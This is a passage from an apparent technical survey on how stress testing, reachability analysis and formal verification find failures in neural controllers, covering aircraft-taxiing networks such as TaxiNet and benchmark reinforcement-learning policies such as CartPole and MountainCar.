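A change of 0.028 is about 7 grey levels out of 255, but the noise has to keep working for many seconds. If the network misjudged the aircraft's position by a constant 3 metres, for example, the aircraft would settle 3 metres from the centre line, so a small steady error doesn't send it off the pavement. At δ = 0.04, pushing constantly in one direction was enough. At 0.035 it wasn't, and the search instead steered the aircraft right, then sharply left and off the pavement. With six options per step, the aircraft swung back and forth across the centre line until it had enough momentum to leave.

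Random noise was far weaker. When Julian and colleagues replaced Marabou's patterns with the strongest of 5,000 random ones at δ = 0.035, the aircraft never got more than 5 metres from the line. To see roughly why, suppose all 128 pixels had equal influence on the rudder. The worst pattern would push every pixel in the harmful direction, whereas most of the pushes in a random pattern would cancel out. The strongest of 5,000 uniformly random patterns would have about a fifth of the worst pattern's effect.

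### How likely are these failures?

AST is supposed to return the most likely failure, but the probability model here is a weak guide to what would happen on a real runway. It scores a noise pattern only by its size, using a normal distribution over δ. It therefore treats Marabou's carefully chosen pattern as just as likely as any other pattern of the same size, even though 5,000 random draws per step never produced anything comparable. The AST result is better understood as a measure of how much deliberate tampering the controller can withstand.

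The ranking of the failures also depends on the units. The published log-likelihoods fit a standard deviation of 0.01 exactly if δ is measured in standard deviations. On that scale, the 11-second failure with the strongest noise is the most likely in the table. But the paper's formula defines the density over δ itself, in pixel units. Using that density adds about 4.6 to the log-likelihood of every step, as in the last column, which makes the 26-second failure with the weakest noise the most likely. With continuous disturbances, "the most likely failure" therefore has a clear meaning only among sequences of the same length.

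Tree search also didn't always find the failure with the highest log-likelihood. When it could choose among six strengths up to 0.035, it returned a 46-second failure with a log-likelihood of −249.5, even though the six options included both full-strength pushes and so still allowed the 21-second failure in the table, at −147.9. With the same options, deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate how good each choice is, found a 27-second failure at −166.7. It took 24 to 36 hours, compared with 1 to 6 for tree search, but the trained network works from many start states instead of one.

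The 0.028 threshold is less exact than it looks, partly because the search at 0.027 covered only one starting point, near the middle of the taxiway.

### The gaps between the dashes

The altered images helped identify a weakness in the network. Julian and colleagues reconstructed what the full camera frames might have looked like and found that the noise darkened the taxiway's edge lines until they were hard to see. In the 21-second failure, the noise also became much more effective at seconds 14 and 15, when the aircraft crossed the centre line in a gap between two painted dashes.

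To check whether the gap mattered, Julian and colleagues ran the same attack from different points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge only when it crossed the line between dashes. The failure therefore depends on how far along the taxiway the aircraft is, which neither of the network's two outputs describes. A designer could respond, for example, by adding a second camera on the left wing, which they suggest studying.

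### A proof over generated images

Reachability analysis needs a formula for the camera image in each state, and nobody has one for a real runway. Katz and colleagues instead trained a conditional generative adversarial network to generate the camera images. One part, the generator, produces images for a given state, and a second network learns to distinguish them from the simulator's images. Training the two against each other makes the generated images more realistic. Besides d and θ, the generator takes two inputs called latents, which represent everything else that changes the image, such as the position along the runway.

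Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, later reran the analysis and described its steps.

1. Shrink the generator. Katz and colleagues trained a smaller, fully connected network to imitate the original generator, because the original was too hard to verify.

2. Join the generator to the controller. The output of one is the input of the other, so together they form a single network that takes four numbers (d, θ and the two latents) and returns the estimated position and heading. The 128 pixels become an internal layer.

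3. Work forwards cell by cell, as in the proof for HorizontalCAS. A grid of 128 by 128 covers distances up to 11 metres and headings up to 30 degrees on either side. That makes 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. Instead of a list of advisories, the network verifier returns the lowest and highest steering angle for each cell, with any permitted latents. Two simple equations then turn those bounds into a box of possible next states:

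d′ = d + vΔt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed (5 metres per second), L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 metres), and Δt is 0.05 seconds. The steering angle φ changes once a second.

Katz and colleagues started from every state within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the runway's heading. The reachable set shrank towards the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so the result also holds for all later times. When Cai and colleagues ran the same method as a baseline, the set took 22 seconds to stop changing and then covered 661 cells, or 4 per cent of the grid. A tighter method that bounds two control steps at once reduced the set to 240 cells.

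The proof that the aircraft stays on the runway covers most start states. The inconclusive cells lie near the edges, and some of them would be unsafe even if the network estimated the aircraft's position perfectly. By the equations above, an aircraft that starts 9.7 metres from the centre and points 10 degrees outwards drifts another 0.37 metres before the steering turns it back, which takes it off the runway. Other edge cells may be inconclusive only because the boxes are too large. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, later separated the failures caused by the network from the unavoidable ones by computing backward reachable sets.

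### Truncation and generator recall

The guarantee covers only the images that the generator can produce from permitted latents. Katz and colleagues kept both latents between −0.8 and 0.8, a restriction called truncation. A verifier needs some limit, and extreme latents tend to produce the generator's least realistic images. But truncation also excludes any real conditions that only extreme latents would reproduce.

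How much image variation a limit on the latents removes depends on how the generator learned to use them. Cai and colleagues' second case study, a car's emergency braking system, is an extreme example. Its generator has four latents drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the verification limits each to within 0.01 of zero. About four draws in a billion would meet all four limits, so the proof covers little more than one image for each distance to the obstacle.

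Generator recall is the share of real camera images that lie within a given distance of some image the generator can produce, so low recall means the generator misses many real images. To estimate it, one takes images held out of training, finds the closest generated image to each, and counts how many are within that distance. For TaxiNet, the "real" images come from the X-Plane simulator, so recall doesn't measure the gap between the simulator and an actual runway.

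Even perfect recall would not extend the proof to the simulator's own images, because an image close to a generated one can still make the network steer differently. The proof would also have to bound the steering for every image within the chosen distance of a generated one. If the attack by Julian and colleagues carries over to the verified system, such a proof would fail once every pixel is allowed to change by 0.028.

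That is about the size of the generator's own errors. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared images from both of the 2021 generators with simulator frames held out from training. The root-mean-square error per pixel was 0.041 for each generator. Their own best model, which replaces the unlabelled latents with physical quantities such as lighting, had an error of 0.032. If their pixel values run from −1 to 1, as their model's output layer suggests, these errors must be halved to compare them with δ, which gives about 0.020 and 0.016.

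These errors aren't chosen to mislead the controller, and random noise of similar size did little harm. But they are too large to assume that the controller responds the same way to a generated image and its real counterpart. For the taxiing task, Akinwande and colleagues tested only image quality, and they note that no formal guarantee links this kind of generator to the camera it replaces.

### Was it the same controller?

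The two studies match on some of the conditions for a fair comparison and differ on others.

| Condition | AST | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 8 × 16 image, two final hidden layers of 8 units | Same image size and same final layers |
| Control law | Rudder command 0.015d + 0.008θ | Steering angle −0.74d − 0.44θ |
| Aircraft | X-Plane's flight model | Two equations |
| Images | X-Plane's image, with each pixel changed by up to δ | Any generated image with latents within ±0.8 |
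| Start | Tree search: one state near the centre line | Up to 10 metres and 10 degrees off |
| Failure | More than 10 metres from the centre line | The same |
| Horizon | 200 metres of taxiing, about 40 seconds | Unlimited once the set stops changing |

The networks have the same shape, but their weights may differ. The control laws are harder to compare because one gives a rudder command and the other a steering angle. If one were a rescaled version of the other, the ratio of the two gains would be the same in both. It is 1.88 in the AST study and 1.68 in the proof. Rounding could just about explain the difference, since a published gain of 0.008 could be anywhere from 0.0075 to 0.0085. The gains also have opposite signs in the two studies, which may only reflect different conventions. The controllers were therefore closely similar and may have been the same, but the published formulas aren't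 enough to tell. Even identical gains wouldn't show that the controllers were the same, since Chakraborty and Bansal used the proof's gains, −0.74 and −0.44, with a different network that takes full colour images.

The difference between the aircraft models may matter more. In the proof's equations, the heading responds to steering without inertia, and with perfect estimates the aircraft returns to the centre line with almost no overshoot. The pendulum-like swings that AST built up in X-Plane might be harder to produce with those equations.

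Still, the difference in permitted images is enough to explain the opposite results. The proof allows for an adversary that sets the latents to new worst-case values every second. For a given state, however, the latents can vary the image in only two ways, while Marabou could adjust 128 pixels separately. The generator can produce almost none of the images available to Marabou. A direct test would be to allow noise of up to δ on each generated image during verification and find the δ at which the proof fails.

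### Changing the weather instead of the pixels

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for failures in Boeing's own TaxiNet by varying the weather, the time of day and the position on the runway, which neither of the other two studies did. Their paper, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, describes a stress test despite its title. They used a toolkit called VerifAI, which draws test conditions from a formal description, runs them in X-Plane and scores each run by its robustness.

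The tests started the aircraft up to 8 metres from the centre line, with its heading up to 30 degrees off course, and up to 2,000 metres along the runway. They also varied the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm. To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centre line in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. Boeing didn't tell the testers which images it had used to train the controller, so they couldn't target gaps in the training data.

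Random sampling was enough to find failures. In about 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement in only 55.2 per cent and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. The testers repeated the failed cases with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, and every one passed. The network, not the steering rule, was therefore responsible for all of the failures.

Fremont and colleagues sorted the runs by condition and found several causes. The system consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It veered off completely about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. They suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the camera's view after noon. When they repeated the tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon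 problems disappeared.

The shadow problem may be specific to that network. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports that the evening shadow had little effect on the TaxiNet controller it examined.

Compared with these tests, Julian and colleagues' 400 clean runs used a different network, but they also left out the early morning, started closer to the centre line and covered a much shorter stretch of runway. Fremont and colleagues stress that the failures they found could easily occur in the real world, unlike failures caused by altering individual pixels. They also tried adding a tyre mark to the runway, which had a negligible effect on the network.

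They then retrained the network on new images, keeping the training set the same size.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Randomly sampled conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on varied conditions removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the controller still had trouble at the intersection. Training on extra images taken there kept the aircraft on the runway, though it still strayed several metres from the centreline, and this network did worse on the rest of the runway than the other two retrained versions.

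Adding failures to an existing training set worked less well. Fremont and colleagues took the network trained on random conditions and trained it further with 20 per cent more images. It met the requirement in 85 per cent of runs when the extra images were also random. The figure stayed at 82 per cent when they came from conditions where a guided search had found failures, and fell to 73 per cent when they came from the intersection alone.

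## Which unsafe states of the taxiing controller did reachability reveal?

Random tests such as those by Fremont and colleagues estimate how often a taxiing controller fails, but they don't map all the start states that lead to failure. In 2022, Chakraborty and Bansal computed such a map for a TaxiNet controller that takes full colour images. They used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which calculates how close the aircraft comes to the runway's edge from each start state. The start states from which it goes over the edge make up the backward reachable tube.

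Unlike AST, this analysis doesn't tamper with the images. It looks for failures that occur with the ordinary view from each position.

### Solving backwards from the runway's edge

The state s has three coordinates: the distance d from the centre line, the distance y along the runway and the heading θ. The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second, and a dot means a rate of change:

ḋ = 5 sin θ, ẏ = 5 cos θ, θ̇ = u

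Here u is the turn rate that the controller commands after seeing the camera image. The margin l(s) = 10 − |d| is the distance to the edge, and it becomes negative once the aircraft is off the runway. The value function V is the smallest margin on the trajectory that starts from s at time t and ends at the horizon T:

V(s, t) = min l(s(τ)), over all times τ from t to T

The tube contains every start state whose value is zero or less.

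In short time steps, the value of a state is the smaller of its own margin and the value of the next state. For example, if an aircraft is 2 metres inside the edge and its next state has a value of −0.5, its current state also has a value of −0.5. The solver can therefore start at the horizon and work backwards. In continuous time, the same rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(s, π̂(s)), l(s) − V(s, t) } = 0, with V(s, T) = l(s)

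Here π̂(s) is the controller's action in state s, f gives the resulting motion, and ∇V is the gradient of V. The first term is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory. If the closest approach to the edge is still ahead, V is less than l, so the second term is positive and the first must be zero, which means V stays constant as the aircraft moves. If the aircraft is closest to the edge now, V equals l.

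π̂ has no known formula because the action depends on a camera image. But a numerical solver needs the action only at grid points, where a simulator can supply it. Chakraborty and Bansal used a grid of about a million states (101 × 101 × 101), covering distances up to 11 metres and headings up to 28 degrees on either side, along a 150-metre stretch of runway. For each state, X-Plane rendered the image, the network estimated the position and heading, and the steering rule gave the turn rate.

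The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid state would take 67.5 days, at 6 seconds per run. (That is enough time for about a million runs, not the 10⁵ that their paper mentions.) Reachability is faster because it needs only one image per state, while simulation renders images along every trajectory, even where trajectories overlap.

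### Runway markings, darkness and the camera

Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the tube for an ideal network that always reports the true position and heading. Start states that are only in the real controller's tube lead to failures caused by the network. In the morning, most of these states were near the edges of the runway, with the aircraft pointing outwards. The camera sees little of the runway from there, and the network's estimates were poor. The tube was also larger to the right of the centre line, where the camera, which is on the right wing, sees less of the runway than it does from the left.

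At 110 metres along the runway, the tube was unusually large for aircraft that started on the right and pointed outwards. When Chakraborty and Bansal simulated one of these starts, the network mistook a painted side marking for the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway. When they covered the marking with a patch of the runway's colour, the aircraft taxied safely from the same start.

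The controller also taxied the aircraft safely at 9 pm, when the marking was hard to see. To check whether the marking's brightness was the cause, Chakraborty and Bansal changed only the marking in the night image, blending in its daytime appearance to different degrees. The error in the estimated position fell as they darkened the marking.

Darkness caused failures elsewhere. At 190 metres along the runway, the tube near the left edge was larger at night than in the morning because the network could no longer pick out the centre line.

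Random simulation would have found the marking failure too. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random runs to find it once, or about 15 minutes at 6 seconds per run. Random search would have found it about 27 times in the 6.5 hours the map took. The map's advantage is that it shows how far each failure extends and makes conditions easy to compare. They found the starting state that fails only at night by laying the night tube over the morning one.

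### Learning the tube for more conditions

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) extended the analysis to three times of day, two cloud conditions and five runways. Each extra condition adds a dimension to the grid, so the paper replaced the grid with DeepReach, which trains a neural network to output V for any state, condition and time. Training penalises the network for violating the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at about a million sampled states, so it doesn't need known values of V to learn from.

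This took about 15 hours, compared with 19 for a grid. The difference was small on this problem but should grow quickly with more dimensions.

On the runway from the 2022 study, the learned tube showed the same weaknesses near the edges and at the side marking. At 110 metres, the night tube was smaller than the morning tube on the right and slightly larger on the left. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal conclude that the controller performs better at night, but the failure at 190 metres shows that this depends on where the aircraft starts. Clouds made little difference, which the three attribute to an averaging filter that removes much of the colour variation from each image before it reaches the network.

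The network's error on a single image did not reliably predict failure. Some starts with a large error were safe because the controller recovered later, while others with a small error led the aircraft off the runway. Changing the error threshold didn't solve this problem. Disagreement among five separately trained networks predicted failure no better, because all five made similar wrong estimates for some failing starts.

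### Using the failures to improve the controller

The tube can be used to label any image as safe or unsafe, based on the aircraft's state when the camera took it. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal trained a detector on 240,000 images labelled this way, from three runways in the morning and at night. The detector warns of failure while the aircraft is taxiing. They tested it on evening images from those runways and two new ones.

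They set the detector's threshold by conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of unsafe images to choose a threshold that should catch a given share of new ones, here 99.5 per cent. In the tests, the detector caught 99.2 per cent of unsafe images on average, but its overall accuracy fell from 94.3 to 89.8 per cent because it flagged more safe images. On one of the new runways, in clear weather, its accuracy was only 72.3 per cent. The method's guarantee assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, which was not true of the evening tests. The guarantee is also relative to the tube's labels, so it can't correct a wrong label.

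When the detector raised an alarm, a fallback controller slowed the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image. This reduced the volume of the tube by 42 per cent, from 25.75 to 14.83 per cent. The real benefit may be smaller. At the reported rate of 25 images per second, the aircraft would need 20 seconds to stop, but the tube covers only the first 10 seconds, so some failures may only have been delayed. In the model, the aircraft can also turn as quickly at low speed as at 5 metres per second, whereas an aircraft steered by its wheels turns more slowly as it slows down.

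Retraining the network with failure images added to its original training set reduced the tube's volume by 20 per cent. On another runway, the retrained controller did worse than the original from some starting states. It also failed where a second runway merged from the right, a scene that the added images did not include.

### Why the map is not a proof

The solver uses the controller's actual action only at the grid points, which are 22 centimetres, 1.5 metres and about half a degree apart, and interpolates between them. If the action changes abruptly between two points, for example because a marking comes into view, the map can be wrong. Interpolation can err in either direction, unlike a sound verifier's outward rounding, so a starting state outside the tube may still lead to failure.

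The learned version adds another source of error, because a network can satisfy the equation well on average and still give the wrong value for a particular state. Its 10-second horizon also leaves out slower failures, and the fastest failure that AST found on TinyTaxiNet took 11 seconds. Both versions assume one fixed image for each state and set of conditions.

The map is therefore better at finding failures, which a replay in the simulator can confirm, than at proving safety.

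### Allowing for the worst perception errors

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, analysed the same steering rule without images in the reachability calculation. They assumed that the network's estimate equals the true state plus an error within fixed limits, and that the error can take its worst value at every moment. With this steering rule, the worst error is always at one of the limits, so they could calculate it exactly.

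Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on a test set of X-Plane images and set error limits to cover a chosen share of them. An aircraft that started on the centre line and pointed straight ahead stayed on the runway for 20 seconds, even with limits wide enough to cover 99.68 per cent of the errors. At 99.7 per cent, the controller could fail. They then varied the two steering gains and found settings that were still safe at that level.

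The figure of 99.68 per cent is the share of test images with errors inside the limits, not the probability of a safe run. The guarantee no longer applies once an error falls outside them. But the assumption is also pessimistic, because Lin and colleagues allowed errors of the same size everywhere, including on the centre line, whereas the 2022 analysis found that the largest errors were concentrated near the runway's edges. The result also depends on the numerical accuracy of their grid-based solver.

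In their second case study, a rover that avoids obstacles, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each grid state with random perception errors and still missed many of the states that their worst-case analysis found unsafe. The estimates had settled within the first 1,000 runs, so more of the same sampling would probably have added little. Random perception errors, like random pixel noise, tend to cancel out.

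### Estimating the probability of leaving the taxiway

A tube shows which starting states lead to failure, but not the probability of failure when the images vary. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated such probabilities for Boeing's TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* by replacing the camera and network with a table of error rates. They divided the taxiway into five bands 3.2 metres wide and the headings into three ranges. They then ran the network on 11,108 images from Boeing and counted how often it reported each band and range. It gave the correct band for 62 per cent of the images and the correct heading range for 70 per cent.

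They combined these error rates with a simple controller and model of the aircraft's motion to form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one and on chance. A program called PRISM then calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The published error rates are enough to work out the first few moves by hand. For an aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead, the main route off the taxiway has three steps:

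1. The controller wrongly turns right, with a probability of 27 per cent.
2. It goes straight instead of turning back, with a probability of 20 per cent.
3. It goes straight again and leaves the taxiway, with a probability of 17 per cent.

Multiplying these gives about 0.9 per cent. Leaving on the left within three moves is more than a hundred times less likely. This matches the larger tube that Chakraborty and Bansal found on the right, although they studied a different network. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain why the network does worse when the aircraft points right.

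They then added a guard that checks the network's neuron activity for patterns associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. About 82 per cent of the images passed. Using the error rates for those images, the same three-move calculation gives about 0.4 per cent.

These probabilities depend on the images being representative of real taxiing. The chain also draws the error at each move independently of the last one, but a painted marking that misleads the network in one image will probably mislead it in the next, so the true risk could be much higher in some places.

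The group also studied the opposite extreme, in which the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) works out which estimates keep the aircraft safe in each state. With perfect estimates, the modelled aircraft never leaves the taxiway, but many wrong estimates are also harmless. For example, if the aircraft is far to the right and pointing right, an estimate that it is in the centre and pointing right does no harm, because the controller will turn left in either case. This helps explain why the size of the error on a single image predicted failure so poorly.

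## What do sampling and verification find on benchmark reinforcement-learning policies?

A few published equations completely define CartPole and MountainCar, two standard benchmark tasks in reinforcement learning, so a simulator and a verifier can work on the same dynamics. The TaxiNet studies had no formula for the camera image and needed a workaround.

In CartPole, a cart carries an upright pole along a track, and the policy pushes the cart left or right at every step to keep the pole from falling. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An episode fails if the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre or the pole leans more than 0.2094 radians (12 degrees). The policy earns one point for each step before that, up to 500.

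In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it first has to back up the opposite hill to gain speed. With p for position, v for velocity and u for the engine command, the equations are:

p′ = p + v

v′ = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p)

The car starts at rest with p between −0.6 and −0.4. A failure means that it reaches the top too late or uses too much effort, because nothing dangerous can happen to it.

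### High scores and rare failures

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, verified policies for both tasks. Their policies are decision trees, not neural networks. A decision tree compares one state variable at a time with a threshold until it arrives at a leaf, which holds an action. The leaves therefore divide the state space into boxes, each with a single action, and this makes reachability analysis easier. For CartPole, the verifier starts with a box that contains all the start states and repeats four operations:

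1. Cut each box along the tree's thresholds, so that every piece has only one action. This is exact.
2. Move each piece forward one step and draw a box around the result, rounding outward.
3. Discard any piece that lies inside another piece with the same action.
4. Stop if a piece reaches the unsafe region. Otherwise continue to step 200.

In MountainCar, position and velocity are closely linked. Boxes can't represent that link, so the verifier uses zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes that can have slanted sides. The verifier can compute exactly how linear motion moves a zonotope, but when it cuts one along a threshold, it has to round the result outward.

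König and colleagues trained 21 CartPole trees with VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a neural network, and 32 with SYMPOL, which trains trees directly by reinforcement learning. They picked three of each kind that averaged at least 490 points over 30 episodes. The verifier couldn't prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and for one the proof stopped after 27 steps. On their own, these results are inconclusive because the boxes are slightly too large and the verifier sometimes runs out of memory.

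Two of the six, both VIPER trees, did turn out to have real failures. In one of them, only 12 of 100 million randomly sampled start states led to a failure before step 200. At that rate, the chance that a test of 1,000 episodes reveals at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.012%

A tester would need about 25 million episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The 0.012 per cent estimate is based on only twelve failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.021 per cent.

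Sampling established these failures, while the verifier gave a reason to doubt a policy with a near-perfect score. Without such a reason, few people would run 100 million episodes of CartPole. The same sampling found failures in 20 of the 21 VIPER trees. The exception, the third of the high-scoring trees, had no failures in 100 million runs. Its failure probability is therefore below about 3 in 100 million with 95 per cent confidence, but the verifier could not show that it is zero. König and colleagues report no concrete failures for the three SYMPOL policies.

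The horizon matters as much here as in the toy loop. Earlier work proved VIPER trees correct on CartPole for the first 10 steps, and all six policies here also pass that test, including the two that fail later.

### Checking the verifier's alarms

König and colleagues measured how often a failed proof on MountainCar reflected a real failure of the policy. For each of six policies, they divided the start interval into 1,024 slices and used the verifier to try to prove that the car always reaches the top within 200 steps. The verifier could not prove this for 2,737 of the 6,144 slices. They also simulated 1,024 runs from every slice. In 2,698 of the unproved slices (98.6 per cent), at least one run did not reach the top in time. The other 39 may be false alarms, or the simulations may have missed the starts that fail.

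So at most 1.4 per cent of the unproved slices were false alarms. But a slice counts as a real alarm if even one start in it fails, so this figure doesn't measure the share of starts that fail. It also comes from a test with fewer, larger slices than the 16,384 König and colleagues used in their main experiments.

A modest number of random episodes would probably have exposed failures in each policy without a verifier, because almost half of the start interval was unproved and nearly every unproved slice contained a failing run. The start states also lie along a single line, which simulation can cover densely. In this task, verification mainly adds a guarantee for the slices that pass.

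The alarms were less reliable on CartPole, where the start region has four dimensions. Each step adds little error, with a median excess of at most 0.02 per cent of a box's width. But over many steps, a box can extend slightly into a neighbouring leaf's region, and that part of the box then takes a different action. To check the alarms, König and colleagues took the part of the start region that led to the first alarm, split it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes got past the step where the alarm had occurred. The first alarm was therefore false in those cases, although a real failure might still follow later.

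König and colleagues argue that false alarms either don't occur or do little harm, because training on the counterexamples improves the policies. It is reasonable to infer from this improvement that false alarms do little harm, but it is weak evidence that the counterexamples are real. A policy could benefit from practising in a state close to failure even if no run from that state ever fails.

### Training on counterexamples

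VESPA is mainly meant to repair policies. When a proof fails, the program traces each violating set back through the actions that led to it, by 10 steps in CartPole and all 200 in MountainCar. It then trains the policy further, starting half the episodes in the traced regions and half in the usual start region. The verifier checks the new policy, and the cycle repeats up to 11 times for CartPole and 5 for MountainCar.

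For comparison, König and colleagues ran the same cycle with every episode starting in the usual region.

| | Before | Trained on counterexamples | Trained on usual starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: mean number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: mean score out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar: runs ending in a full proof | none | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
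| MountainCar: mean score | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Most of the improvement came from more training, with or without counterexamples, but counterexamples sped up the improvement. On CartPole, two rounds with counterexamples improved the policy as much as ten rounds without them. After three rounds, the policy trained on counterexamples had the longer proof in 26 of 48 matched pairs and the shorter one in 5.

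The final CartPole figures are harder to compare because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and 26 of the 48 without. Those runs give only a lower bound on the number of safe steps, so policies from two such runs can't be ranked against each other. The verifier did not prove any CartPole policy safe for the full 200 steps. König and colleagues also excluded 13 trained policies for which the verifier ran out of memory before it found any violation, so the starting average of 63.8 doesn't describe CartPole trees in general.

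The repaired policies' score dropped from 496 to 423. In CartPole a lower score means that the pole falls or the cart leaves the track sooner, so by the usual test the repaired policies were less safe than the originals. König and colleagues suggest that this happened because the extra training episodes ended at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps, so the training did little to reward staying in a position from which the policy could continue.

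*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) describes a way to train neural controllers using both a worst-case safety requirement, verified over a limited number of steps, and an average-case requirement, measured in simulation.

### A neural MountainCar controller, proved and then sampled

VESPA can cut its boxes exactly only when each threshold involves a single variable, but a neural network's decision boundaries can run at any angle. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) shows how to convert neural controllers for both tasks into equivalent trees. However, a tree that reproduces slanted boundaries exactly needs slanted cuts, so VESPA could no longer split its boxes without rounding.

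*Verisig* (2018) verified a neural MountainCar controller directly. The network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and each neuron applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function σ that satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ). *Verisig* can therefore rewrite the network as differential equations, combine them with the car's equations, and pass the whole loop to Flow*, an existing reachability tool.

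Researchers usually consider MountainCar solved if a controller averages at least 90 points over 100 runs. The car gets 100 points for reaching the top and loses some for every use of the engine. *Verisig* instead tried to prove a score of at least 90 from every start state. It divided the start interval into 13 parts and succeeded for 12 of them, which took about three hours in total. The proof failed for the leftmost part, from −0.6 to −0.59, and a simulated run from −0.6 scored 88. Training had probably included few starts from that part, and the paper proposes adding more, much as VESPA later did automatically.

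Two years later, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues tested this verified controller in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020). They kept the start positions for which the proof holds but gave the car a small random velocity, with a standard deviation of 0.01 (the car's top speed is 0.07). In 50 million simulated runs, the score fell to 90 or below about 16 times per million. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1.6 per cent chance of including such a run.

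The proof and the failures don't conflict, because the proof covers only cars that start at rest. Almost none of the 50 million sampled starts had a velocity of exactly zero, so the simulations tested the same network almost entirely from starts the proof doesn't cover.

Sinha and colleagues wanted to estimate such small probabilities with far fewer runs. Their method moves a group of samples towards low scores in stages, estimates how much rarer each stage is than the one before, and multiplies the ratios. With the same simulation budget, its typical error was about 31 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for plain random sampling. An older staged method, adaptive multilevel splitting, did worse than random sampling, at about 74 per cent. Its samples did not move easily around the thin, irregular region of starts that lead to failure.

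### When one decision is enough

The claims for Verisig and VESPA are multi-step, meaning they cover whole trajectories. Claims about "verified" policies are often narrower. The tool comparison by Marzari and colleagues includes CartPole policies, but it tests only whether sensor noise can change a single decision. Of the methods in their overview, only three address multi-step safety, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification.

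A one-step check can support a claim about all later steps if it covers the right set of states. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) explains this with a car that must keep its position p above zero. The controller chooses a velocity v at least once every T seconds. If p + Tv > 0, the car stays above zero through the next decision. So if a verifier proves that the network chooses such a v for every positive p, the car stays above zero forever. The positive positions then form an invariant, a set that the closed loop can't leave.

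Prebet and colleagues used the same idea for a neural network that drives a car on a simulated highway. They used a theorem prover to prove that the car never hits the one in front if it always follows certain rules about when to brake. The invariant contains the states from which braking can still prevent a collision. They then used a network verifier to look for states in the invariant where the network breaks the rules.

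The first network was trained in ordinary simulated traffic, where cars rarely brake hard. This network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car in front made an emergency stop. A second network, trained with frequent emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 runs. The verifier still found 11,059 regions in which the second network breaks the rules.

Breaking a rule doesn't always cause a crash, so Prebet and colleagues ran simulations from representative states in those regions. They recorded 8,713 crashes with an emergency-braking car in front and 4,852 in ordinary traffic. They suspect the simulator normally draws its start states from a small part of the permitted range. The clean test puts the crash probability at no more than about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but only for the kinds of start states the test used.

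This is a strong example of verification finding failures in a neural policy that had passed its tests. A thousand random runs is a weak test, though, and Prebet and colleagues didn't try a guided search.

### Guided search on neural policies

A policy's own reward can be a poor guide when searching for failures. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* argues that a well-trained agent's reward stays high almost everywhere, so it gives the search little direction. CartPole is an extreme case because every step earns the same reward until the episode fails. The paper's alternative directs tests towards likely failures while keeping the tests varied, and it cut testing effort by more than half compared with random testing on four benchmarks. Halving the effort would still leave more than 12 million episodes for the CartPole tree that failed 12 times in 100 million.

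*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) chose difficult start states without using the policy's reward. The test program first searches for its own way through the video game *Super Mario Bros.* and records the states where the search had to backtrack. It then places the trained agent near these states and checks whether the agent can escape.

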